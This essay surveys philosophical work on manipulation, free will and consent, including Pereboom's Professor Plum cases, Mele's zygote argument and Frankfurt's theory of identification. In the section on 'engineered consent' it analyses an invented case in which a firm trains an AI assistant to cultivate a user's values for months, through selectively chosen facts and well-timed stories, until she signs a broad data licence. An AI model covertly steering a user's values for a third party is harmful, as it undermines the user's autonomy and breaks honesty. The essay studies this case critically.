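# Manipulation arguments about free will and consent shaped by AI

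## What does it mean for consent to be a person's own?

A person consents when she permits someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Patients consent to surgery, and website users consent to the collection of their data. Philosophers have written about consent mostly in medical ethics, sexual ethics and political theory. Philosophers of free will have spent decades studying imagined cases in which someone else produces a person's choices or values, to work out when an action is a person's own. Both debates apply when a person gives permission for reasons that the party asking for it has deliberately cultivated in her.

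Few writers have connected the manipulation discussed in free-will theory with the everyday kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites only two works that do, Long (2014) and Todd (2013). Anyone who wants to apply a result from one debate to the other has to supply most of the connecting steps.

### What consent does

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) starts with an example in which a man who is late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and she agrees. Until she agrees, he has a duty to her not to take it, and she has a matching right. By agreeing, she waives the right and so removes the duty. Taking the car may still be bad, since the trip may be trivial and her family may need the car that week. But he no longer wrongs her as he would have by taking it without asking.

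Valid consent is agreement that releases another party, called the consent-receiver, from a duty owed to the person who agrees. Philosophers disagree about whether privately deciding to waive the corresponding right is enough, or whether the person must also communicate that decision. The dispute matters little for a signed form, because signing it communicates the decision.

Renzo argues that people have the power to consent because it lets them shape their lives as they wish. Someone who wants to stay healthy can let a surgeon cut her, and someone who wants to keep her plants alive can let a neighbour into the flat. Without this power, they could carry out their plans only by getting the surgeon or the neighbour to wrong them. Renzo adds that the power also serves the person who receives consent, who needs a fair chance to find out what his duties are so that he does not wrong someone by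 accident.

Both halves of that answer are harder to accept when the receiver has helped shape the person's wishes. If the power to consent exists so that a person can live as she wishes, it may matter who shaped those wishes. And a receiver who spent months bringing about a signature seems less able to plead good faith than one who takes it at face value. These points extend Renzo's account to a new kind of case, and they don't yet show that anything is wrong with the consent.

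### The usual conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the standard requirements for valid consent in medical ethics: the person must be competent to decide, have the relevant information, and agree voluntarily.

Competence is the capacity to understand the decision and make it. A small child lacks it, and so does someone who is very drunk.

Consent is most obviously uninformed when the person receiving it lies. It is also uninformed when a doctor, without lying, hides a grim prognosis or explains it in Latin that the patient can't follow. It is harder to say how much the person receiving consent has to disclose. One legal standard requires a doctor to mention whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, while another requires him to mention whatever this particular patient would find relevant, given her own idea of a good life.

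Consent isn't voluntary if it is coerced. Most philosophers think coercion involves a threat that the person will end up a good deal worse off if she refuses, either than she is now or than she ought to be. Many bioethicists also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so alluring that it clouds the person's judgement, though philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than those bioethicists assume.

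A. John Simmons gives a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). He adds that the person must intend to give consent, and that what she agrees to must be acceptable (nobody can consent to become a slave). He lists "undue influence" and exploitation, along with coercion, as threats to voluntariness. That leaves room for manipulation to count too, and most medical ethicists think manipulation can invalidate consent. They agree much less about which influences count. For example, it is still an open question whether a patient's consent is valid if the doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, so that the whole sounds brighter.

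None of these conditions requires a person to have good reasons for consenting. People may consent on a whim or to impress the boss, to take two examples from *The Scope of Consent*, and still give valid permission. If consent required wise or deeply considered motives, many ordinary permissions would be invalid.

### Three senses of "her own"

When people say a decision was a woman's own, they may mean that she is the one who acted. For example, she signed a form intentionally, and nobody forged her signature or moved the pen for her.

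They may mean that she signed because of values that are really hers, rather than an urge she disowns or a purpose that somebody else installed in her.

Or they may mean that the act has authority. It binds her, or releases someone else, as only her own act could.

Acting on one's own values is not enough to give one's consent authority. A woman who hands her purse to an armed robber acts on a value that is as much hers as any other, since she wants to stay alive, but the robber gets no right to the purse. A nine-year-old who loves animals might sign her savings over to a shelter out of sincere concern, but the shelter should give the money back.

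Whether it is necessary is a harder matter, and it is the main question from here on: can consent have authority when the values behind it are not the person's own? The whims might suggest that it can, because a permission given to impress the boss holds good even if the giver thinks poorly of that motive the next morning. But nobody planted the wish to impress the boss in order to collect the permission, so the example doesn't reach the case that matters. (The threefold division is a working tool, put together from both debates. It is not a standard one in either.)

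### Free will and the manipulated agent

In the free-will debate, Derk Pereboom, who argues that nobody has the kind of free will that blame presupposes, asks what makes an action a person's own in such a way that she deserves blame or praise for it. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that this desert is basic, meaning that she deserves the blame or praise simply because she acted with an understanding of the act's moral status, whatever good or harm the blame or praise would do. If desert of this kind exists, a man who poisons his neighbour's dog, knowing that it is wrong, deserves blame even if blaming him will not reform or comfort anyone.

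Determinism often seems to threaten such desert. It is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with those laws, already settled what each customer in a café would order for lunch today. Choices would still affect what happens, since a customer who got soup would have got it because she chose it.

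Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can hold that an official who considers a bribe and turns it down acts freely, even though the distant past fixed that he would. Incompatibilism is the view that people cannot act freely and responsibly if determinism is true, so the same official did not refuse freely, however carefully he thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) uses the two labels only for claims about free will, as do some other works, but many writers now use them for claims about moral responsibility.

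Looking harder at the official won't settle the dispute. He seems free to one side, and to the other he is one more link in a chain. This is where the manipulated people come in. An incompatibilist looks for a person whom nearly everyone will excuse, and then tries to show that determinism would put all of us in the same position. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the common form of the argument:

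1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for what she does.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

The stories that support the opening premise vary a good deal. In one of Pereboom's, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man's reasoning more selfish just before he decides to commit a murder. In one by Alfred Mele, psychologists replace a gentle woman's values overnight with those of a killer. Such stories are awkward for compatibilists because the storyteller can add whatever a compatibilist theory requires for freedom, such as that the victim responds to reasons or endorses their own desires.

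Manipulation stories can also test theories of what makes a value a person's own, which is probably their more important use in the study of consent. A philosopher imagines someone who meets a theory's conditions because a manipulator arranged it, then considers whether it is still believable that the values are hers.

According to De Marco and Cyr, John Martin Fischer thinks that when we feel uneasy about the victim in these cases, we are noticing a loss of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, someone may be to blame for acting on values that are not her own, and we could not infer what her signature permits just from whether she is to blame for signing.

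### Global and ordinary manipulation

Pereboom's neuroscientists and Mele's psychologists have powers that advertisers and parents lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation accordingly distinguishes global from ordinary manipulation. Global manipulation rewrites all or most of a person's values or ways of reasoning, usually by extraordinary means such as brain surgery, divine intervention or radical indoctrination.

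Ordinary manipulation uses everyday tactics to steer a single choice or belief. In the entry's example, Irving has run out of reasons to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He might charm her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages, or nag until she gives in. Tonya remains recognisably herself, with her memory, her character and most of her opinions intact.

This difference is one reason to be cautious about extending the free-will cases to everyday life. People generally don't think a sales pitch robs them of free will. They think they could have resisted it, and may blame themselves afterwards for not doing so. But if global manipulation takes away a person's freedom entirely, ordinary manipulation might take away a little of it, in one part of her life. The entry raises this possibility and leaves it open.

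Much of the recent interest in manipulation comes from worries about technology. In 2025, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation and applied it to artificial intelligence, among other things. An AI system that talks to the same person every day makes it harder to distinguish global from ordinary manipulation, because it could use ordinary means for long enough to change more than a single choice.

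### The case of Mara

In an invented case, Mara uses an AI assistant every day. The firm that runs it wants her medical and location records, and has trained the assistant to obtain signatures on data licences. Over six months, the assistant selects true facts about medical research and moving stories about patients, and picks good moments to bring them up. Mara gradually comes to care more about medical research and less about privacy, and she signs a broad data licence. When she later thinks it over, she endorses both signing and the values that led her to sign. The assistant told her nothing false and nobody threatened her, but nobody told her what the firm had trained the assistant to do.

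Mara's consent is an example of engineered consent, which is consent given because of reasons or values that another party produced in order to obtain it. The term describes only how the consent came about, not whether it is valid.

She does well on the usual conditions for consent. She is a competent adult, and nothing in the six months has damaged her ability to reason. She understands what she is licensing, she meant to give permission, and no threat or bribe moved her. Her reasons are much more respectable than a wish to impress the boss. The breadth of the licence can't be decisive on its own, though it might concern bioethicists, who usually disapprove of blanket consent. Since 2018, federal rules in the United States have let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial.

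The information condition is the least clearly met, because the firm withheld information. But a receiver normally has to disclose only what he will do with the permission and what the risks are. A charity that sends out a touching letter doesn't have to explain why it chose the photograph in it. People also change one another's values on purpose all the time, as teachers and friends with a cause do. If valid consent could never rest on a value that someone else meant a person to have, few adults could consent to much.

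Many people would still hesitate, because the firm that now holds the permission cultivated the person's reasons for giving it, and did so because it wanted the permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent, the case for demanding robust consent tends to be stronger when an intervention is riskier, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and no supervision. That point is about medicine, but the firm's position looks similar.

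Mara's reflection is also less reassuring than it seems, because she checks her signature against what she cares about, which is among the things the firm set out to change. The same problem affects the disclosure standard based on what the particular person would find relevant. Six months earlier, Mara might have wanted to know exactly who could see where she had been each day, but now she may not think to ask.

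## What does Pereboom's four-case argument show?

Pereboom's best-known manipulation argument is about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Pereboom first published it in 1995 and revised it in books of 2001, 2014 and 2022. He describes the murder in four versions. Plum reasons in much the same way in each, but the causes of his reasoning change, from manipulation by neuroscientists in the first to nothing more than determinism in the last. Pereboom thinks that anyone who excuses Plum in the first version has no good reason to blame him in the last.

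Kristin Mickelson, in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017), describes the argument as a revival of one that Richard Taylor published in 1963. Taylor imagined a physiologist who wires a man to a set of buttons, each of which makes him will a particular action. One button makes him will his finger to squeeze the trigger of a rifle, and the shot kills a passer-by. Taylor was arguing against the view that a person is free as long as nothing stops him from doing what he wills. The man is free on that view, but Taylor thought he was obviously a puppet.

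Compatibilists have since proposed much more demanding conditions. Pereboom has Plum meet all of them, because if Plum failed to meet one, a compatibilist could excuse him and still blame everyone else.

### The four cases

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists the features that Pereboom gives Plum and the compatibilists who thought them important:

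- Plum acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him (David Hume and A. J. Ayer).
- He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, unlike a smoker who wishes his craving would leave him alone (Harry Frankfurt).
- His reasoning responds to reasons, so that in some other situations he would have chosen differently (John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza).
- He can understand moral reasons and use them to control what he does (R. Jay Wallace).

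Pereboom stipulates that Plum has these features in every case. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) quotes the 2001 versions of all four stories.

In Case 1, neuroscientists have created Plum, who is as much like an ordinary human being as his origin allows. They use something like radio signals to produce his mental states directly, from moment to moment. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press buttons that make him reason selfishly, which leads him to kill White. They often make him selfish, so he isn't acting out of character. They don't give him an irresistible desire, and he typically follows moral reasons when he has less to gain.

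In Case 2, neuroscientists again created Plum, but they can't control him directly. They programmed him in advance to weigh reasons in a way that often, but not always, favours himself. In his current situation, the selfish reasons are very strong, and his programming ensures that he will reason his way to murder. He still has the general ability to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and he still wants to have the desire he acts on.

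In Case 3, Plum's family and community shape his character instead of neuroscientists. They trained him strictly when he was too young to prevent or change it, and he grew up exactly as selfish as in the earlier cases. He can grasp moral reasons and act on them, but his selfish reasons prevail and he kills White.

In Case 4, Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a world where determinism is true, and nobody has programmed or drilled him. The past and the laws of nature lead him to kill White through the same kind of reasoning and the same arrangement of desires as in the earlier cases.

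### The argument in steps

Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, and Buckareff both set out the argument as a list of premises. Their versions differ slightly, but the main steps are these:

1. Plum is not responsible for killing White when neuroscientists control him directly (Case 1).
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility changes between Case 1 and Case 2, between Case 2 and Case 3, or between Case 3 and Case 4.
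3. So Plum is not responsible when he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world (Case 4).
4. If compatibilism were true, Plum would be responsible in Case 4, because he meets all the conditions that compatibilists have proposed.
5. So compatibilism is false.

"Responsible" here means deserving blame in the basic sense. Most manipulation arguments go straight from a manipulated person to an ordinary one. Pereboom adds cases in between, which makes each step smaller and harder to reject.

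When the neuroscientists program Plum in advance instead of controlling him from moment to moment, there is a delay between what they do and what he does. Pereboom thinks that a delay alone can't make someone responsible. Strict training then replaces the programming, and Matheson describes such conditioning as a sort of programming spread out over time. The last step, from strict training to ordinary determinism, is the most disputed, because other people no longer make Plum what he is. Many readers will feel that they excused him only because someone else controlled him. Pereboom replies that they would excuse him just as readily if a machine that nobody had designed produced his states.

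In the neuroscientists' stories and the story of the strict community, Plum's action results from a deterministic process that goes back to things he couldn't control. Pereboom thinks this best explains why Plum is not responsible in those stories, and it applies equally to Case 4.

Matheson, a compatibilist who nonetheless defends the argument against several objections, thinks it doesn't need determinism to explain why Plum isn't responsible. If Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and nothing relevant changes afterwards, he isn't responsible in Case 4, whatever the reason. The explanation would matter to someone who wants to know what takes responsibility away, but it has a weakness. Buckareff supposes that the neuroscientists' interference makes the murder more likely without guaranteeing it. Plum seems no more responsible than before, even though the murder is no longer determined.

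An incompatibilist can answer that causes beyond a person's control excuse him whether or not they guarantee the result. But then determinism no longer seems to be the problem. Mickelson accepts something close to this. She and Neil Levy think manipulation arguments support the view that nobody can act freely in any world, because the sort of person each of us starts out as is a matter of luck.

Pereboom's argument gets so much attention partly because of an earlier one by Harry Frankfurt. In 1969 Frankfurt imagined that Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, unaware that a man called Black was ready to make him do it if he wavered. Jones seems responsible although he couldn't have avoided the shooting. The example convinced many philosophers that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, but depends on whether the action comes from the person in the right way. Michael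 McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, thinks that for these philosophers the dispute over determinism depends largely on manipulation arguments.

### Why Pereboom rewrote Case 1

In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state while they control him. Several critics, including Fischer, Mele and Lynne Rudder Baker, doubted that someone in this condition is acting at all. If he isn't, compatibilists can agree that he isn't responsible without drawing any conclusion about ordinary people, who plainly do act.

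In 2014 Pereboom revised the story so that the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, making him briefly more selfish. Plum is already often selfish, but he would not have killed White without the intervention. He still does his own reasoning afterwards. Pereboom compares the intervention with everyday influences, such as hearing that the home team has lost, which can make a person less generous for a while without stopping him from acting.

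The comparison helps to show that Plum is still an agent, but it also makes him easier to blame. Matheson points out that a motivational poster saying "just do it" might have had the same effect on Plum, and he sees no reason why a chance trigger should excuse a man who is often selfish anyway. He thinks Pereboom unnecessarily replaced a powerful case with a weak one.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, published in 2006, is shorter and avoids the trouble over Case 1. The goddess Diana wants a certain act done decades from now. The universe is deterministic, and she knows enough about its present state and laws to work out what sort of zygote would grow into a person who will do it. She makes that zygote, and it develops into a man called Ernie, who deliberates when the time comes and does what she planned.

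An incompatibilist then argues that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, because of the way Diana produced his zygote. The incompatibilist adds that Ernie's zygote differs in no important way from any other zygote in a deterministic universe, since every zygote's features, together with the rest of the world, settle what the person will do. So, the argument concludes, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

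Nobody alters Ernie's brain or interrupts his thinking after the zygote is made. McKenna notes that Ernie's life is like many real lives, apart from the first moments of the zygote's manufacture. This makes it hard to deny that Ernie is an agent, but also less clear that he should be excused. McKenna thinks compatibilists can say outright that Ernie acts freely and is responsible, though he is not willing to say the same about Plum in Case 1. Mele, who is undecided about compatibilism, is not convinced either way.

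### The hard-line reply

A compatibilist who takes the hard line rejects the premise that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. McKenna recommends this to compatibilists in general because he thinks the alternative only delays the problem. If a compatibilist excuses Plum because he lacks some feature her theory requires, Pereboom can rewrite the story so that the neuroscientists supply it. To prevent this, she would have to explain why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna knows of no convincing reason to think this is impossible.

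So McKenna begins at the other end, with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man with a full emotional life. He went through the same moral development as other healthy people, and he might feel remorse, ambivalence, or even pride about killing White. A reader who is undecided about determinism should find it an open question whether Plum is responsible. She can't assume that he isn't, because that is what the argument is supposed to prove. McKenna then uses Pereboom's own claim that nothing relevant changes from case to case. If it is unclear whether Plum is to blame in Case 4, it is also unclear in the other three cases, where he is strictly trained, programmed, or directly controlled by neuroscientists.

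This is much weaker than the claim that Plum deserves blame in Case 1, but McKenna thinks he doesn't need the stronger claim. Pereboom is the one giving an argument, so reasonable doubt about its opening premise is enough to stop it from succeeding.

Pereboom replied in 2008 that people can be undecided in different ways. Someone who is sure that nothing could settle the matter will carry her doubt from Case 4 back to Case 1. But someone still looking for an answer should be willing to learn from a clearer example. A juror who can't tell whether a complicated deal was fraudulent might be helped by a simpler one in which the same trick is obvious. Pereboom thinks the stories about neuroscientists can help an undecided reader in this way, by showing her what was wrong in the ordinary case.

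McKenna agrees that the neuroscientists' stories should move an undecided reader some way towards incompatibilism, but not all the way. He thinks the details of Plum's inner life can also clarify the matter, and that they favour compatibilism. He finds further support in real people whose characters owe a great deal to events they didn't choose. One of his examples is Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to feel that nobody should waste a life, and she regards that experience as one of the sources of her freedom. Most people would hold her responsible for how she lives, and Pereboom admits that disagreeing with them counts against his view.

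McKenna also distrusts judgments about very strange cases. People learned to call one another responsible in a world where conduct comes from genes and surroundings, and nobody knows what the concept of responsibility would be like if teams of neuroscientists commonly controlled people's lives.

This seems a good reason to put less weight on Case 1, and perhaps on Case 2. It is a much weaker reason to discount Case 3, which involves a strict community, because some children do have upbringings like Plum's. McKenna mentions Robert Harris, a real murderer who suffered extraordinary abuse as a child, and many people hesitate to blame Harris fully once they learn about it. But they are unsure, so their reaction gives the incompatibilist weaker evidence than Case 1 was meant to supply.

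Not every compatibilist can follow McKenna from Case 4 back to Case 1. Matheson has taken the hard line elsewhere, arguing that people are still responsible after someone has replaced their whole moral personality. But he can't bring himself to blame Plum in the original Case 1, where neuroscientists control him from moment to moment. He still thinks Plum is responsible in Case 4, but finds that this judgement doesn't carry over to Case 1.

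### The choice from Plum's side

Another version of the hard line starts from the manipulated person's own point of view. Suppose that Plum in Case 2 is White's only heir, needs money badly, and sees a way to smother her that nobody would detect. Suppose he also knows that neuroscientists programmed him, but not what he will do. Knowing about the programming doesn't help him decide, and he still has to weigh the money against the wrong of killing her. If he concludes that his choice is a sham and does nothing, he has in effect chosen to let White live, and his program produced that choice just as much as it would have produced a murder.

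On this view, people who judge Plum should see the choice as he has to, attending to his reasons and leaving the programming aside. Fiction makes this easy. The holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* knows that he is following a program and wonders whether he deserves any credit for saving a man's life. A viewer who has followed him through the decision may well feel that he does. Plum is easier to see as a machine because we know him only from a paragraph or so.

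Pereboom answers that we should consider both Plum's agency and his manipulation, and that a compatibilist who asks us to look only at his agency is assuming what she needs to prove. The dispute depends largely on whether judging someone requires the same point of view as deciding what to do. A man who is offered a bribe can't decide whether to take it by thinking about his bad upbringing, but a judge might still take that upbringing into account when she sentences him. The argument from Plum's point of view explains well why he can't excuse himself in advance, but it explains less well why nobody else may excuse him afterwards.

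### The soft-line reply

A compatibilist who takes the soft line agrees that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and looks for a difference between him and ordinary people in a deterministic world. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010), who is the same philosopher as Mickelson, begins by pointing out that in the 2001 version the neuroscientists directly produce Plum's every state, yet Plum also regulates his own behaviour. It isn't obvious how both can be true, so she goes through the ways Plum and the neuroscientists might share control.

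If Plum's own states and the neuroscientists' signals were each enough to cause the murder, he would have killed White without the neuroscientists, and a compatibilist can hold him responsible. The neuroscientists might instead pass signals from one of his states to the next, like an artificial nerve. If they pass on exactly what his own states would have caused, he again seems responsible. If they alter the signals, they have taken over, and Plum no longer regulates his behaviour as Pereboom says he does. The same two possibilities arise if Plum and the neuroscientists each supply part of the cause.

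Demetriou concludes that Pereboom faces a dilemma. If Plum keeps control of his own states, nothing excuses him. If the neuroscientists take control, Plum is excused, but only because he is no longer an agent. An ordinary person's thoughts at one moment help to cause their thoughts at the next. When the neuroscientists are in control, Plum's thoughts follow one another like the frames of a film, without one causing the next. On reflection, Demetriou thinks this is true even if the neuroscientists give Plum the thoughts he would have had anyway, as long as they choose them for their own reasons. Determinism doesn't stop people's earlier thoughts from causing later ones, so this excuse doesn't apply in Case 4.

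Matheson replies that the neuroscientists would be foolish to work in this way. They want Plum to reason his way to a murder, so they would do better to start him on a selfish line of thought, monitor his brain, and intervene only when one thought wasn't enough to produce the next. Matheson compares them to a friend who keeps badgering us about something we wouldn't get round to on our own, which works only because we have already agreed to do it.

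Plum's thoughts would then cause one another, with some help from outside. Matheson says that everyone's thoughts need this help. For example, a hungry man decides to eat the cake in his fridge partly because there is a cake in it. The neuroscientists' first intervention does interrupt what Plum was thinking, but the sound of a breaking window would interrupt it too, and hearing that sound doesn't stop anyone from being an agent.

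Matheson makes a plausible case that the neuroscientists could control the outcome without cutting Plum's thoughts off from each other. It is harder to say whether Plum is still excused. The more his own thoughts contribute to his decision, the more the neuroscientists resemble the badgering friend, and people are responsible for what their friends badger them into doing. Matheson says that he, at least, still can't blame Plum.

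### Is Plum deciding at all?

Buckareff uses the philosophy of action to reach a conclusion like Demetriou's, and applies it to the newer Case 1 as well. He starts from Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he hasn't let go intentionally, because the desire caused the movement in the wrong way.

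An intention can also lead to its result through another person's decision. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who knows what a man intends to do and decides, on one occasion, to produce the nerve impulses that will carry it out. The man's body moves as he intended, but whether it moved was up to the neurophysiologist, and many philosophers deny that the man acted. John Bishop calls a causal path that runs through someone else's intentional actions "heteromesial".

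Buckareff thinks Plum is in the position of Peacocke's man. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists ensure that he settles on murder. On Buckareff's theory, to exercise agency, an agent has to form an intention in response to reasons and then guide the process it begins through to the end. Plum starts the process, but the neuroscientists guide it. So he never really decides to kill White, and nothing follows from his case about people who do decide, even if determinism is true of them.

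Buckareff allows that outside help can leave agency intact. A device that replaced a damaged part of Plum's brain and let him make decisions would be a part of him, with no plans of its own. Buckareff also rejects Pereboom's comparison with the home team's defeat, because a fan who hears about the loss is responding to something in his surroundings, and nobody is steering his deliberation towards an outcome they have chosen.

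In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press their button before Plum weighs his reasons. Buckareff counts this as guidance because they know and intend the result. But suppose a woman wants her brother to refuse to lend their cousin money, and she tells him that his team has lost because she knows the news will make him refuse. It would be strange to conclude that he never decided to refuse. Buckareff could answer that the news gives him something to respond to, while the button works directly on Plum's brain. But then it matters how the influence works, as well as what the neuroscientists know and intend, and it still isn't obvious that one early intervention takes the whole decision away from Plum.

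Even if Plum isn't an agent in Case 1, Pereboom could begin with the programming in Case 2. Demetriou tries to rule this out by reading the program as a substitute for the neuroscientists that keeps interfering with Plum's states throughout his life. But she admits that her objection fails if the program only gives Plum a starting character and then leaves him alone. She regards that as a new and better argument, and groups it with other stories in which someone creates a person and then doesn't interfere. Buckareff doesn't rule out such stories either, but he suspects that the four-case argument gets its intuitive force from Case 1 and would lose much of that force if it began with a later case.

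In the 2014 version, as Cohen explains, the brain processes behind Plum's reasoning and decision are exactly the same in all four cases. A soft-line reply to these remaining stories therefore has to rest on a difference outside those processes, for instance in Plum's history or in what other people did, that excuses him in one case and not in another. Compatibilists who think that only the agent's present state of mind matters can't appeal to such a difference, which pushes them back towards the hard line.

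### Basic desert and good influence

If the argument succeeds, no one in a deterministic world, including Plum, deserves blame in the basic sense. Pereboom can still say that some lives are better than others. He thinks we can enjoy and celebrate what Ann has made of her life, even though he doubts that her history left her free and responsible.

Pereboom's argument works only if direct brain control, programming, strict training and an ordinary upbringing are alike in everything that matters to basic desert. He arranged the four cases to make the differences between them seem unimportant for that purpose, so the cases can't explain why Ann's childhood was a better influence than a team of neuroscientists. Deciding which influences are acceptable requires looking at those differences, such as whether anyone deceived Plum or used him for their own ends.

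The hard-line reply doesn't help with this either. Even if Plum deserves blame for the murder, the neuroscientists may still have wronged him badly by manipulating him. And if Pereboom is right, then in a deterministic world neither Mara nor a patient who signed a data licence after reading a leaflet in a waiting room deserves praise for signing, but whether either signature gives anyone permission is a separate question.

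## Is a value a person's own if she endorses it now?

Nora plays the viola. Most evenings she wants to practise, but she also wants to lie on the sofa and read a detective novel. Both desires are hers in the sense that she has them. But people sometimes say that a craving or a fit of temper "wasn't really me", and philosophers of autonomy have tried to work out what this could mean.

On a structural theory, a value or desire is a person's own because of how it fits her other attitudes now, whatever its origin. To find out whether Nora's wish to practise is her own, we would look at how she regards it today and ignore the fact that her father made her play scales when she was six. If such a theory is right, a value that one person deliberately gives another can still be entirely the second person's own.

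### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt published the best-known structural theory in 1971. He starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as practise the viola. People also have second-order desires, which are about their other desires. For example, Nora might wish she were keener to practise.

*Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by the philosopher Ted Sider, defines two more of Frankfurt's terms. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be her will. Nora has a second-order volition if she wants to act on her desire to practise. A novelist who wants to feel a desire to go to the casino for research, but doesn't want to act on it, has only a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. His examples are animals and small children, who act on whichever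 impulse is strongest.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, says that a person makes a desire her own by identifying with it. If Nora identifies with her desire to practise, she is active when it moves her, because it is part of her. If she rejects a desire, she treats it as something outside herself. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden impulse to kill a son he loves. The impulse is real, but since he rejects it completely, it doesn't give him even a weak reason to act on it.

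Identifying with a desire need not take much effort. Frankfurt thinks people do it most of the time without noticing, and that they can accept a desire with weary resignation as well as with enthusiasm. He describes them as consenting to have their attitudes. So Nora may have identified with her desire to practise even if she has only resigned herself to letting it take over her evenings.

A person is wholehearted when she does what she wants to do, wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, and has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it. Frankfurt thinks such a person has as much freedom as we can conceive of. He calls her condition "purely structural" and says that blind chance, or a chain of causes indifferent to her wishes, could produce it. He thinks a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for the attitudes she finds in herself, whether or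 not she caused them. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them.

### Wanting and valuing

Gary Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. He imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, although she doesn't value the child's drowning. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) pairs this example with one by Warren Quinn, who imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or even to end the silence. The state would explain why he turned a radio on, but he would see nothing good about having done it.

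*Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) adopts Alfred Mele's definition, on which to value a thing is to be drawn to it and believe that it is good. The definition is broad enough that a person can value peanut butter. Nora has only an urge if she reaches for her viola the way Quinn reaches for the radio, but she values practising if she thinks the slow movement is worth getting right, even if she has never considered her own desires.

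Watson's distinction makes it harder to disown a desire simply by disapproving of it. Suppose Nora promised the quartet she would learn her part, but reads her novel instead while disapproving of herself. Talbert discusses a case of this kind and thinks such a person may well be to blame, because she cared too little about her promise to keep it. He quotes Watson's remark that strong desires usually seduce people rather than overpower them. Someone who is seduced has been partly won over, so seduction may explain what she did but rarely excuses it.

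So Nora's desire to read seems to be hers in the way that matters for blame, even though she doesn't endorse it. Manipulation raises the opposite worry, that a person might endorse a value that isn't hers.

### Installing the endorsement

Suppose the quartet's cellist is tired of Nora's wrong notes and secretly hires a hypnotist with powers that no real hypnotist has. While Nora sleeps, the hypnotist gives her a strong desire to practise for three hours every night. If he stopped there, Frankfurt could deny that the desire was hers, because she would find it baffling and try to resist it. So the hypnotist also makes her want to be moved by this desire and removes any attitude that might conflict with it. He designs these changes to fit Frankfurt's theory, so by morning Nora is wholehearted and meets all of the theory's conditions.

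Robert Kane raises the same objection using *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. The planners have conditioned the residents from childhood to want only what they can have, and the founder boasts that there is no freer place on earth. The residents are content with their desires and act on them gladly. Kane thinks their wills are still not their own, because other people created their purposes.

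Kane is an incompatibilist, but some compatibilists agree with him about Frankfurt. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that Frankfurt requires only the right "mesh" between a person's desires and the desires she wants to act on, and that brainwashing can produce this mesh.

A defender of a structural theory might look for an ability that the hypnotist has damaged. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control can't critically examine their implanted values and change them. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a manipulator can leave this ability intact and make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she usually starts from them when she evaluates herself. If Nora wonders whether to see more of her friends, she will first ask how much practice time she would lose. She reflects as well as she did before, and nearly always decides in favour of the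 viola.

Watson's distinction doesn't rule out the hypnotist's manipulation either, because he can give Nora a sincere belief that the slow movement deserves three hours a night, along with the desire to play it.

### What makes the endorsement hers?

Frankfurt's theory has a problem even when nobody has hypnotised Nora. According to the theory, her desire to practise is her own because she wants it to move her. But what makes that second-order desire her own? If it is her own because of a third-order desire, the same question arises about the third-order desire, and so on without end. If the second-order desire needs no such support, it is unclear why the first-order desire needed any.

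In 1971 Frankfurt answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. When Nora commits herself to practising, she also settles whether she wants to want to be moved by the desire to practise, without having to consider each level in turn. Similarly, his later account of wholeheartedness requires only that no higher-order desire conflicts with what she is doing.

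This explains why Nora can stop reflecting, but not why her stopping point has any special authority, since the hypnotist can also make a commitment decisive and remove conflicts. Talbert, who largely agrees with Frankfurt, assumes that critics who care about the history of a person's values will still think there is a regress to deal with.

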